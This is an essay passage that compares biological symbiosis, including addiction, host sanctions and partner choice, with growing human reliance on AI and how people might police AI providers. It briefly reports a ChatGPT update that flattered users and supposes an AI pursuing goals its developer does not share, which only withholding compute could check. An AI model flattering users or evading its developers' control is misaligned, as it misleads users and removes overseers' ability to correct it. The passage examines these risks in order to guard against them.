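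Exploitation may even be the easier way for a partnership to begin. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) argues that partnerships founded on mutual benefit often need complex mechanisms to keep them stable. A host that profits at its symbiont's expense does not need the symbiont's cooperation, and benefits to the symbiont can evolve later.

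The exploited bacteria in *Euplotes* may gain nothing while their host gains a great deal, whereas *A. tabida* is an addicted host that may have gained nothing from the bacteria that thrive in it.

### Could there be hidden benefits?

A symbiont may help its host in ways that nobody has measured. Dedeine and colleagues examined only a few traits in the laboratory, and *Wolbachia* might protect wild wasps from heat or disease. Hoffmann and Cooper complain in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (2024) that researchers often assume harm to the host without demonstrating it. A symbiont's effects can also change within a few decades, as when one *Wolbachia* strain went from lowering egg production in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* to raising it.

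Theory also gives a reason to expect some benefit, at least early on. Many *Wolbachia* strains cause cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which embryos die if the father carries the bacterium and the mother does not. This gives infected females an advantage, but only once infected males are common. Hoffmann and Cooper conclude that while such a strain is still rare, it must raise its host's fitness in order to spread. This argument may not apply to the strain that *Asobara* needs for its eggs, because two other strains cause the incompatibility in that wasp. The needed strain could have spread alongside them without helping the wasp.

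Removing a symbiont cannot by itself show whether the host benefits from it, and researchers have read the same result both ways. Filarial worms, which cause river blindness and elephantiasis, suffer massive cell death when they lose their *Wolbachia* bacteria. In *Anti-filarial Activity of Antibiotic Therapy Is Due to Extensive Apoptosis*, Landmann, Voronin and colleagues (2011) took this to mean that the bacterium clearly benefits the worm. By 2017 Sullivan, a co-author of that paper, was presenting the same finding as a likely case of addiction.

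What the symbiont provides is more informative. Bedbugs also need *Wolbachia*, but they live on blood, which is poor in B vitamins, and the bacterium has genes for making these vitamins that the bedbug lacks. That is good evidence of a gain, whereas insects could always make eggs. Still, a missing gene is not conclusive unless we know whether the host's ancestors could make the product, since Jeon's amoebae also rely on their bacteria for a product they once made themselves.

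Hammer suggests examining whether hosts can evolve independence from their symbionts. If a host is merely addicted, a few mutations might undo its adjustments to the symbiont. The cured Canadian wasps that still make some eggs hint that the necessary variation exists. A plant that relies on rhizobia for nitrogen has no such prospect, because no plant has evolved to take nitrogen from the air by itself. Hammer's proposal still needs testing, and a host's failure to evolve independence would not prove that it benefits from the symbiont, since an addiction can also become irreversible.

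The best evidence would come from infecting some populations of a host, leaving others uninfected, and letting both evolve for many generations in several environments. If the infected hosts became dependent but never outperformed the others, it would be hard to defend the claim that dependence had a hidden benefit. Even this experiment would not work for a symbiont that makes a new way of life possible, as *Buchnera* did for aphids, because the uninfected populations could not live on sap at all. Lynch and colleagues accept that symbionts can do this, but doubt that the result is always progress, citing the cicada, which is now locked into a 17-year life cycle.

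## How far people already depend on AI, and AI on people

The argument that people could become parts of AI-run collectives assumes that people and AI come to need each other and that this need becomes hard to undo. People could come to need AI in three ways. They could lose a skill, never learn it because AI did the work they would have practised on, or work for an institution that can no longer operate without AI. Practice could restore a lost skill, but an institution might still need AI even if everyone in it were as skilled as before.

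### Losing a skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill through disuse, which renewed practice should in principle reverse. The most discussed case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark likely growths on the screen during the search.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that adopted AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true effect could be slight or large.

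After the software arrived, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies to do with AI, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier and later periods being compared. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

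Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection rates. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors, but chance would produce the same pattern, since centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have rates closer to average in the next.

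A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

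| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared in an analysis that accounted for differences between individual doctors. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

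This trial has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors had not benefited from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the contrast with Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, so they may have got out of the habit of searching hard. The Norwegians had stopped using it. If this is right, the loss fades once people stop using AI. But the trial did not measure the Norwegian doctors' unaided performance while they were still using AI, so it cannot show that their performance ever declined.

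*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which teams would receive an AI tool in random order until all of them had it. Researchers could compare the unaided performance of teams that had used the tool for different lengths of time. This should distinguish lost skill from changes in effort, patients or the service as a whole. Randomly assigning extra training as well could show whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline.

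### Never learning it

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

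The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although it is closer to 15% of the available points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was also not significantly faster.

Quiz scores varied greatly with how participants used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three extra minutes. But participants chose their own approach, so those who learned more may have been more curious or more able from the start. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure how much either group would remember a month later or how quickly the AI users could catch up. In the first pilot study, 35% of the programmers told to work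 without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite clearer warnings.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, using easier tasks. Some participants had an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

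| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass the screening by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

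These experiments are better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of lost skill, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and they were tested immediately after losing access to the AI, so the effect might fade within hours. Liu and colleagues say they do not know how long it lasts or whether it builds up with daily use.

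*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used AI for a task did no worse than others when later questioned about it without AI. In the experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution, either with or without AI, and then answered questions about the problem without AI. Among those with less education, people who had used AI did slightly better on the questions, by 0.17 standard deviations.

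Participants in Argentina could earn up to about 18 dollars for doing well, which may have kept them thinking even when AI could do the work. The later questions were also about a problem they had just worked on, so the result suggests that they understood their own answers but does not show that they could have solved a new problem alone.

Evidence from classrooms and workplaces is also mixed. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which students practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions and then scored 17% lower on exams without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better by some measures than those who trained without it. Their study was retrospective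 and compared only six doctors.

In a larger example, a company gave AI suggestions to its customer support agents, who then resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, as Cruces and colleagues note. During software outages, agents who had worked with the AI kept some of their improvement, and they kept more if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from the AI, perhaps because it showed them good answers that they then had to use with real customers.

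Employers may not notice when people who use AI fail to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who worked without AI improved substantially. People who used AI scored well with its help, but those scores overstated how well they did later on their own.

*The enrichment paradox* goes further, with a mathematical model in which "human-AI symbiosis" can cross a threshold into irreversible dependence. It sets the model's forgetting rate to reproduce declines such as the Polish one, so the model cannot show that those declines were losses of skill, let alone permanent ones.

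### Organisations without AI

Few organisations give up AI to see what happens, so most of the evidence on institutional dependence comes from interruptions. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had problems on the afternoon of 3 September 2026. Monitor remarked in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that the world, surprisingly, had not stopped, and the times it gives imply that the problems with ChatGPT and Claude overlapped for about an hour and a half. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports over 35,000 US complaints about ChatGPT. Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, assumed that people who relied on AI at work were having a bad day.

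The 35,000 complaints reflect annoyance more than dependence, and they are few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. An office can get through an afternoon without the service by putting work off, but that is little evidence of how it would manage for a month.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that less experienced software developers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban began, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) warns that the immediate effects of a ban are a poor guide to its lasting ones, and tracks developers from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. But ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so studies of the ban can reveal little about dependence in 2026.

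In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One described being "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

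All ten participants said that chatbots had held back their skills, but Oh and colleagues did not test this. They interpret the disruption as a sign that people had organised their work around AI, not that they had lost ability. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen people who already depended on chatbots. The diaries also contain evidence of pressure to use AI, which skill tests miss. Participants felt that they could not stop while everyone around them was using it, and one student's professor had recommended it for paperwork.

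An institution can also lose its alternatives to AI without anyone losing a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which AI cut the work of reading breast scans by 44%. A hospital that responded by employing far fewer radiologists could not quickly return to the old system, even if those who remained were as skilled as before. The trial does not show that any hospital has done this. In the Norwegian clinics, by contrast, endoscopists stopped using AI and went on treating patients.

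A lost skill, unlike a deleted gene, can be regained with practice, and the loss is not inherited. Never learning the skill could be more serious, because each generation has to learn its skills from someone. If one generation of programmers never learned to find errors without AI, the next might have nobody to teach them. A skill could disappear this way in a few decades, whereas a symbiont's genome takes millions of years to decay badly.

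A lost practice can sometimes be recovered, though with difficulty. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, but no longer knew how to make the material. Few records of the process remained, and nearly all the staff who understood it had left. Engineers worked it out again after years of delay.

### The cost of stopping and the benefit of starting

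Outages and diaries show what people lose when AI goes away, which may be more than they gained by adopting it. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost AI solved 71% of the final problems, while people who had never had it solved 77%. Measuring the value of AI by taking it away would therefore overstate the benefit by six percentage points, because the baseline would be 71% instead of 77%.

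Trials that randomly assign AI to some people give a fairer comparison. In the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. Sánchez also describes a trial in which GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores on open-ended diagnosis (76% with it, 74% without). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to a capable AI did not mean that doctors used it well.

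Even a good trial cannot measure the effect of everyone adopting AI at once. If every firm adopts it to keep up with the others, each would lose customers by stopping, even if none is better off than before. That would be a commercial version of evolutionary addiction. The Swedish result suggests that some dependence on AI will instead come from a real benefit.

### What AI still needs from people

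AI models need computers to run on, and people supply nearly everything the computers need. Chips may be the hardest part to replace. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Software helps design the chips, and robots carry silicon wafers around the factories, but people still build the factories, obtain the raw materials and repair the equipment. Data centres also need power stations, transmission lines and cooling. Automation can reduce the human work behind each chip or kilowatt-hour, but the total amount of human work can still grow because developers want so many more of both.

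Machines can already handle some maintenance. While training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled all but three without significant human help. It could restart the training, but people still had to replace broken chips.

The need for human data and expertise is shrinking faster. Language models still learn first from text that people wrote. But in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, and developers now train language models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Models also grade one another's answers and write much of the code that goes into their successors. They still need people to judge answers that a computer can't check, such as advice about a family quarrel,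 and to report events that no sensor records.

AI also depends on people for money and legal standing. Investors and customers pay for the chips and electricity. No major legal system treats an AI as a person that can own a data centre or sign a contract, so a human or a company has to do these things. An AI agent can make purchases from an account someone has given it, and the human's role may shrink to an occasional signature. The legal need could disappear much faster than the physical ones, because a parliament could make AI a legal person with a single vote, but chip factories would still need people to run them.

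At the end of 2026, AI is the obligate partner and people are the facultative one. If all AI stopped tomorrow, many firms would suffer and some patients would get worse care, but people would survive and have children. If all people disappeared, data centres would probably shut down within weeks as power and cooling failed. The models would remain on storage devices for a while, with nothing to run or copy them. The closest biological match is the pair of *Paramecium* strains in which the algae cannot live alone but the host can live without them, though it does better with them in bright light.

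The first premise is therefore only half true so far, and nobody has shown that people's reliance on AI is hard to undo. If both trends continue, so that people need AI more and AI needs people less, the more likely result is that people will be unable to live without AI while AI can do without them. That would reverse today's arrangement rather than create the mutual dependence found between a cell and its mitochondria.

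## Partner fidelity, partner choice and sanctions

An organism can depend on a partner that exploits it. Legumes such as peas and soybeans house soil bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules, and feed them carbon compounds in exchange for nitrogen. Fixing nitrogen, or converting nitrogen gas into a usable form, takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to reproduce. Since a plant usually hosts several strains at once, a strain that fixes no nitrogen, which biologists call a cheat, can live on food that the plant makes with nitrogen from the others.

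If nothing held cheating strains back, they would leave more descendants than helpful ones and gradually replace them, until the plant gained nothing from its bacteria. Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils, yet the partnership has lasted for tens of millions of years. People who rely on AI have a similar problem, because their need for a service does not make its provider act in their interest.

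### Three ways to make helping pay

In 1991, the evolutionary biologists James Bull and William Rice distinguished partner fidelity from partner choice as explanations for how cooperation evolves. Joel Sachs and colleagues refined the scheme in 2004, as did Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers in 2006.

In partner fidelity feedback, two partners stay together long enough for one partner's gain to benefit the other. For example, when a bacterium passes from a host to its offspring, a healthier host produces more offspring for the bacterium's descendants to live in. In partner choice, an organism associates with the partners most likely to help it. Some reef fish let smaller cleaner fish eat their parasites, and leave if a cleaner bites healthy flesh instead. Sanctions apply once an exchange is under way, when one partner, such as a plant, cuts the rewards of another that fails to deliver. The term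 does not imply an intent to punish.

Authors distinguish choice from sanctions differently. Foster and Wenseleers count leaving a bad partner as a form of partner choice, whereas Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, limit partner choice to selection before the relationship starts.

If helping costs the helper an amount c, it pays under these conditions:

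- With partner fidelity feedback, rb > c, where b is the partner's gain and r is the share of it that returns to the helper.
- With partner choice, qV > c, where V is the value of a place in the partnership and q is how much helping raises the chance of getting or keeping one.
- With sanctions, pd > c, where d is the penalty for not helping and p is the chance of incurring it.

Suppose that helping lowers a bacterium's fitness by 2 units and raises its plant's by 10. If 30% of the plant's gain returns as extra food, the bacterium gets back 3 units and benefits from helping. But if ten unrelated strains share that food equally, the helper gets back only 0.3. Now suppose that the plant cuts supplies to 60% of failing nodules, which lowers the fitness of the bacteria in them by 4 units. A strain that doesn't help loses 2.4 units on average, more than the 2 it saves. If the plant cuts supplies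 to only 40% of failing nodules, the average loss is 1.6. Adding the 0.3 from the returned food (partner fidelity) brings the incentive to help to 1.9 units, still less than 2, so a strain does better by cheating.

Partner choice could solve the same problem at the start of the partnership. If helpful strains were 30 percentage points more likely to enter a root, and a place there was worth 8 units, helping would gain a strain 2.4 units on average. This only works if the plant can tell helpful strains from unhelpful ones before letting them in.

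### Bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen

In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested for sanctions by stopping cooperative rhizobia from fixing nitrogen. They grew soybeans with a single strain and replaced the air around some of the nodules with argon and oxygen, which they estimated would cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. In all three experiments, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen did worse, and their reproductive success fell by about half. Genetic differences between strains could not explain the result, since they used only one.

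Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment, which counts against the possibility that the bacteria ran short of nitrogen themselves. The affected nodules also became less permeable to oxygen within 48 hours. Nodules normally become more permeable when soil nitrogen is scarce, so this looked like a specific response to bacteria that had stopped supplying nitrogen.

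Peas cannot keep bad strains out, so they have to rely on sanctions. Westhoek and colleagues gave them a normal strain and a mutant that differed only in lacking a working copy of one gene needed for nitrogen fixation. Across mixtures from 1:10 to 10:1, each strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture. But the mutant's nodules grew to less than half the area of the normal strain's.

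Westhoek and colleagues argue that sanctions should evolve rather than partner choice when a partner's quality shows only after the exchange begins. Rhizobia do not fix nitrogen until they are inside a nodule. They also evolve much faster than plants, so cheats could soon evolve to pass any test the plant applied before admitting them. A plant that responds to the nitrogen it receives can penalise a failing strain whatever the reason it fails. But it has to build the nodule first, an arrangement that *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* calls "pay-first, evaluate-later".

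The penalty also depends on which other strains the plant has. In 2021 Westhoek and colleagues reported experiments with a strain that fixed nitrogen at an intermediate rate. Its nodules were large and healthy when the only other strain fixed nothing, but small and white when the plant also had a strain that fixed more. The plants had reduced the carbon supply to these nodules before any difference in size was visible.

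Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, found that pea plants compare rhizobial strains across the whole root system. They split each plant's roots between two pots, with a better strain in one and a worse strain in the other. The worse strain's nodules were about as small as when both pots contained both strains. Peas also responded to fairly small differences. A strain that fixed about 67% as much nitrogen as the best one formed smaller nodules alongside it than alone.

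A cheat gains some protection by sharing a nodule with a better strain. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026), peas treated both strains in a shared nodule alike, penalising the helpful bacteria along with the less effective ones. *Managing Friends and Foes*, another study of peas, did find selective sanctions within shared nodules, but they weakened when aphids attacked the plant.

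It is less certain that sanctions reduce the number of cheats over generations. In pea nodules, the bacteria that fix nitrogen leave no descendants, and only undeveloped bacteria can return to the soil. Underwood and colleagues found no fewer undeveloped bacteria in sanctioned nodules after 28 days, though the nodules were smaller. Earlier work had found that the number of these bacteria collapsed by day 56. Westhoek and colleagues also cite a soybean experiment in which a non-fixing strain lost no fitness in the first five weeks.

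### Wasps that arrive without pollen

Some fig trees impose a much harsher penalty. Fig flowers grow inside the fig, where the wasps that Licklider took as a model of symbiosis lay their eggs. A female enters, lays eggs in some of the flowers, pollinates those and others, and dies inside. Her daughters later carry pollen to another tree. In some fig species, wasps collect pollen and place it on the flowers, which takes time and energy. In others, pollen sticks to the wasp's body, so pollination takes no extra time or energy.

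Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied four actively pollinated and two passively pollinated fig species in Panama. They put one wasp, with or without pollen, in each fig. The actively pollinated trees dropped more of the unpollinated figs, killing the larvae inside, and fewer young wasps emerged from the unpollinated figs that ripened. In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were only 2.8% as likely to ripen as pollinated ones, and each ripe one produced 4.9% as many wasps. Multiplied together, these figures give a cheating wasp 0.14% of a pollinating wasp's fitness. In *Ficus popenoei*, the figure was 67%. The two passively pollinated species showed no sanctions.

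Cheats were most common where the penalty was weakest. About 5% of the wild wasps of *F. popenoei* carried no pollen, compared with about 0.5% of those of the other actively pollinated species. All 2,151 passive pollinators examined carried pollen. The wasps of *F. popenoei* also usually share a fig, and Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) point out that a cheat can escape part of the penalty when helpful partners share its fig or nodule. The effect of weak sanctions is hard to separate from that of sharing because there were only four actively pollinated species.

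### Plants and fungi that reward each other

In these examples only the plant withdraws rewards, but both partners can sometimes impose sanctions. Most land plants trade carbon for phosphorus with fungi in their roots. One plant can connect to several fungi, and one fungus to several plants, so each has alternative partners.

In 2011 Kiers and colleagues grew *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of alfalfa, with fungi that supplied different amounts of phosphorus, and used labelled carbon to trace the plant's sugars. The plant sent more sugar to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. In other experiments, with roots in divided dishes, the fungi transferred more phosphorus to the roots that provided more sugar. Kiers and colleagues concluded that neither side could enslave the other, because each could reward better partners.

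But having several partners does not guarantee fair terms. In a 2012 study, Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum joined by a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied most of the network's carbon, while the flax supplied little but received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus the network provided. The sorghum grew almost as well as it would have otherwise, so the unequal trade may have done it little harm.

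### Punishment or ordinary self-interest?

A plant that stops feeding a useless nodule may only be saving food, not punishing the bacteria inside. *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) uses the economics of employment contracts to distinguish two explanations. Hosts may have evolved to punish cheats at some disadvantage to themselves, or partners may benefit from helping because a healthy host has more to give back, which is called partner fidelity feedback. The paper concludes that published data on legumes, and on yuccas and the moths that pollinate them, fit partner fidelity feedback and do not support the punishment explanation.

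The Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) explains that, on this view, a plant responds to a cheat as it would to any setback, such as infertile soil, and to a helpful bacterium as it would to a patch of sunlight. The soybean experiment is consistent with this view, because the nodules in argon lost supplies even though their bacteria were a normally helpful strain that had no nitrogen to fix.

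Megan Frederickson, a co-author of that paper, went further in 2013, arguing that cheats were too uncommon in figs, yuccas and legumes to have driven the evolution of sanctions. Plants could already have been shedding unproductive fruit or roots for other reasons. Researchers also dispute whether many true cheats exist. *Cheaters must prosper* defines cheating by relative fitness, so a strain that contributes little counts as a cheat only if contributing less helps it outcompete others. The review found many poor partners but very little evidence that they gained this way.

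Part of the disagreement is over what "sanctions" means. Weyl and colleagues use the word for punishment that also harms the host, whereas Westhoek and colleagues expect sanctions to evolve only if they save the plant resources. By the latter definition, a plant that starves a cheat to save resources is imposing a sanction, even if the response first evolved for another purpose. Jandér (2016) takes a middle position, noting that sanctions often use mechanisms hosts already had for moving resources between tissues.

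The dispute is also partly about evidence. In a simple version of the self-interest account, busy nodules draw more carbon because they use more. Underwood and Poole object that peas would then send more carbon to a strain that used it for its own reproduction, which does not fit earlier experiments. The figs also seem to do more than shed useless fruit. All six species dropped every fig that had received neither a wasp nor pollen, but only the actively pollinated species penalised wasps that laid eggs without pollinating. Passive pollination is older, which suggests that the penalty evolved after pollination began to require effort from the wasps. But the active species all come from one branch of the fig family tree and the passive ones from another, so some other difference between the branches could explain the penalty.

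A cheating partner loses just as much whether its host's response evolved to punish cheating or for another purpose. The response's origin matters more in a new partnership, because if hosts mostly adapt existing responses, a host without a suitable one may have no protection against cheating by a new kind of partner.

### Why dependence weakens the threat

A host can sanction a poor partner only if it can do without what that partner supplies. When Underwood and Poole varied the proportions of two strains in peas, the worse strain's nodules grew larger as it occupied a larger share of the roots. Where it dominated, they were nearly as large as the better strain's. Underwood and Poole think that such a plant cannot get enough nitrogen from the few good nodules, so it has to keep feeding the rest.

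If so, a plant with another source of nitrogen should be able to be stricter. Kiers (2006) found this with rhizobia that fixed nitrogen at between 1% and 100% of their potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed, and plants penalized poor fixers more severely when given nitrate, a form of nitrogen plants can absorb directly. But Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) found in *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that nitrate eliminated differences between nodules in common beans. A plant with ample nitrate may not need any of its bacteria, so it may give good and bad strains equally little support.

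*Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism* describes a mathematical model in which plants and bacteria bargain. In this model, the plant can give more to better bacteria only when those bacteria also improve its options in dealing with other nodules. A plant with two strains sometimes does worse than a plant with either strain alone.

The same problem affects anyone whose main threat is to leave. Let v be the value of staying with the present partner, w the value of the best alternative and k the value lost in switching. Leaving is worthwhile only if w − k is greater than v, so the partner can let v fall as low as w − k without giving anyone a reason to go. If w is 100, v can fall only to 95 when k is 5, but to 60 when k is 40. Dependence raises k. If the only alternative is to manage alone, dependence also lowers w, because people lose the skills and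 equipment they would need.

### Smartphones as parasites

In their 2025 paper *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?*, philosopher Rachael Brown and evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks use ideas from symbiosis to argue that phones began as helpful partners, but that some apps now serve companies and advertisers better than they serve users. ANU Reporter quotes Brown as saying that these apps are "designed to keep us scrolling", to make people click on advertisements and even to provoke outrage.

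Brown complains that phones frustrate what users say they want, which is a different kind of harm from the loss of fitness that a biological parasite causes. The comparison between phones and parasites is more useful for what it implies about policing. Brown says that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it, and phone users have trouble with both. Exploitation is often hidden, and people have handed over tasks such as navigation and remembering to their phones, which makes the phones harder to give up. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown adds that the ease of use that makes phones so helpful can also be exploited.

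A pea plant responds to its bacteria based on nitrogen, which is what it needs from them. Phone users can't directly measure whether an evening of scrolling did them any good, but the company can measure exactly how long they scrolled. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that individuals are "outgunned" by what technology companies know about them. They favour collective limits, such as Australia's ban on social media for children and restrictions on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

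### Detecting and leaving a failing AI

AI systems present the same difficulties, beginning with detection. In 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete real tasks, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown may no longer occur, but the experiment shows that how helpful an AI feels can be a poor measure of how much it helps.

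Users can even reward a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, after users in a small trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, following widespread complaints. Extreme flattery was easy for the public to recognise, but people would find it much harder to notice an AI that gave slightly worse financial advice or steered them towards one company's products.

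Firms are better placed to compare partners side by side, as peas do. A firm can give the same tasks to two AI systems, check the results and move its spending to the better one. This requires staff who can still judge the work. The comparison fails if both systems make the same mistakes, which is likely when developers train them on similar data. Peas have the same weakness, since they tolerate a mediocre bacterial strain when nothing better is available.

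Checking an AI's work also costs money, and can look wasteful when failures are rare. Biologists have noticed a similar paradox in hosts that discriminate between partners. If sanctions eliminated every cheat, hosts would gain nothing from being able to impose them and might lose the ability. Foster and Hanna Kokko suggested in 2006 that new cheats, arising by mutation or arriving from elsewhere, help to preserve it. A firm can plant known errors in an AI's work to test its supervisors and keep them in practice even while the AI performs well.

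Switching is easy for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, and harder for a bank that has built its software and procedures around one supplier. For both, switching to another AI is different from doing without AI. Competition between AI companies might keep prices low and quality high but make it no easier for people to manage without AI. Similarly, a legume that favours better rhizobia still gets its nitrogen from rhizobia. Partner choice can therefore protect people from a particular company while they become more dependent on AI as a whole.

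States can inspect records that users never see, and they can deny a company access to an entire market. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information about their data, a way to object to its use in training, and an age check. But Italy could easily do without ChatGPT at the time. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on a single company's AI would find such a ban much harder to impose.

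Partner fidelity feedback may not make policing less necessary when customers depend on a product. A company that earns money from subscriptions benefits if customers stay for years, whether they stay because they are satisfied or because they have forgotten how to work without the product. In the condition rb > c, the company's return is supposed to come from the customer's gain. When dependence keeps customers paying, part of that return comes from their loss, and a long relationship can make the problem worse.

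### Who the partner is

A sanction changes behaviour only if it affects whoever or whatever controls that behaviour. A starved bacterium leaves fewer descendants, so the penalty falls directly on the lineage that failed. When a customer cancels an AI subscription, the company loses money but the model is unaffected, and its successors improve only if the company changes how it trains them.

Downes quotes Brown and Brooks as saying that a smartphone's activity partly reflects "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it". The same is true of an AI product, so for most purposes the company is the partner to watch. Its interests depend on who pays. If advertisers fund a free chatbot, users can withhold only their attention and data. An employer usually chooses and pays for the AI used at work, while the employee or patient bears the consequences of a bad decision and has no subscription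 to cancel. Cancelling can also be as blunt as a pea's treatment of a shared nodule, because a customer who leaves over one harmful feature also stops paying for the useful ones.

Penalties on a company can restrain an AI only while the company controls it. If a system pursued goals that its company did not share, a fine or a boycott might change the company's behaviour without changing the system's. People would have to withhold something the system needed, such as computing power, or constrain it directly, as some hosts control their symbionts without bargaining. While AI still depends on people, they could withhold such resources by acting together, but an individual user could not. Each hospital or government office that cannot operate without AI makes a collective shutdown harder.

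## Inheritance of symbionts and shared reproductive fate

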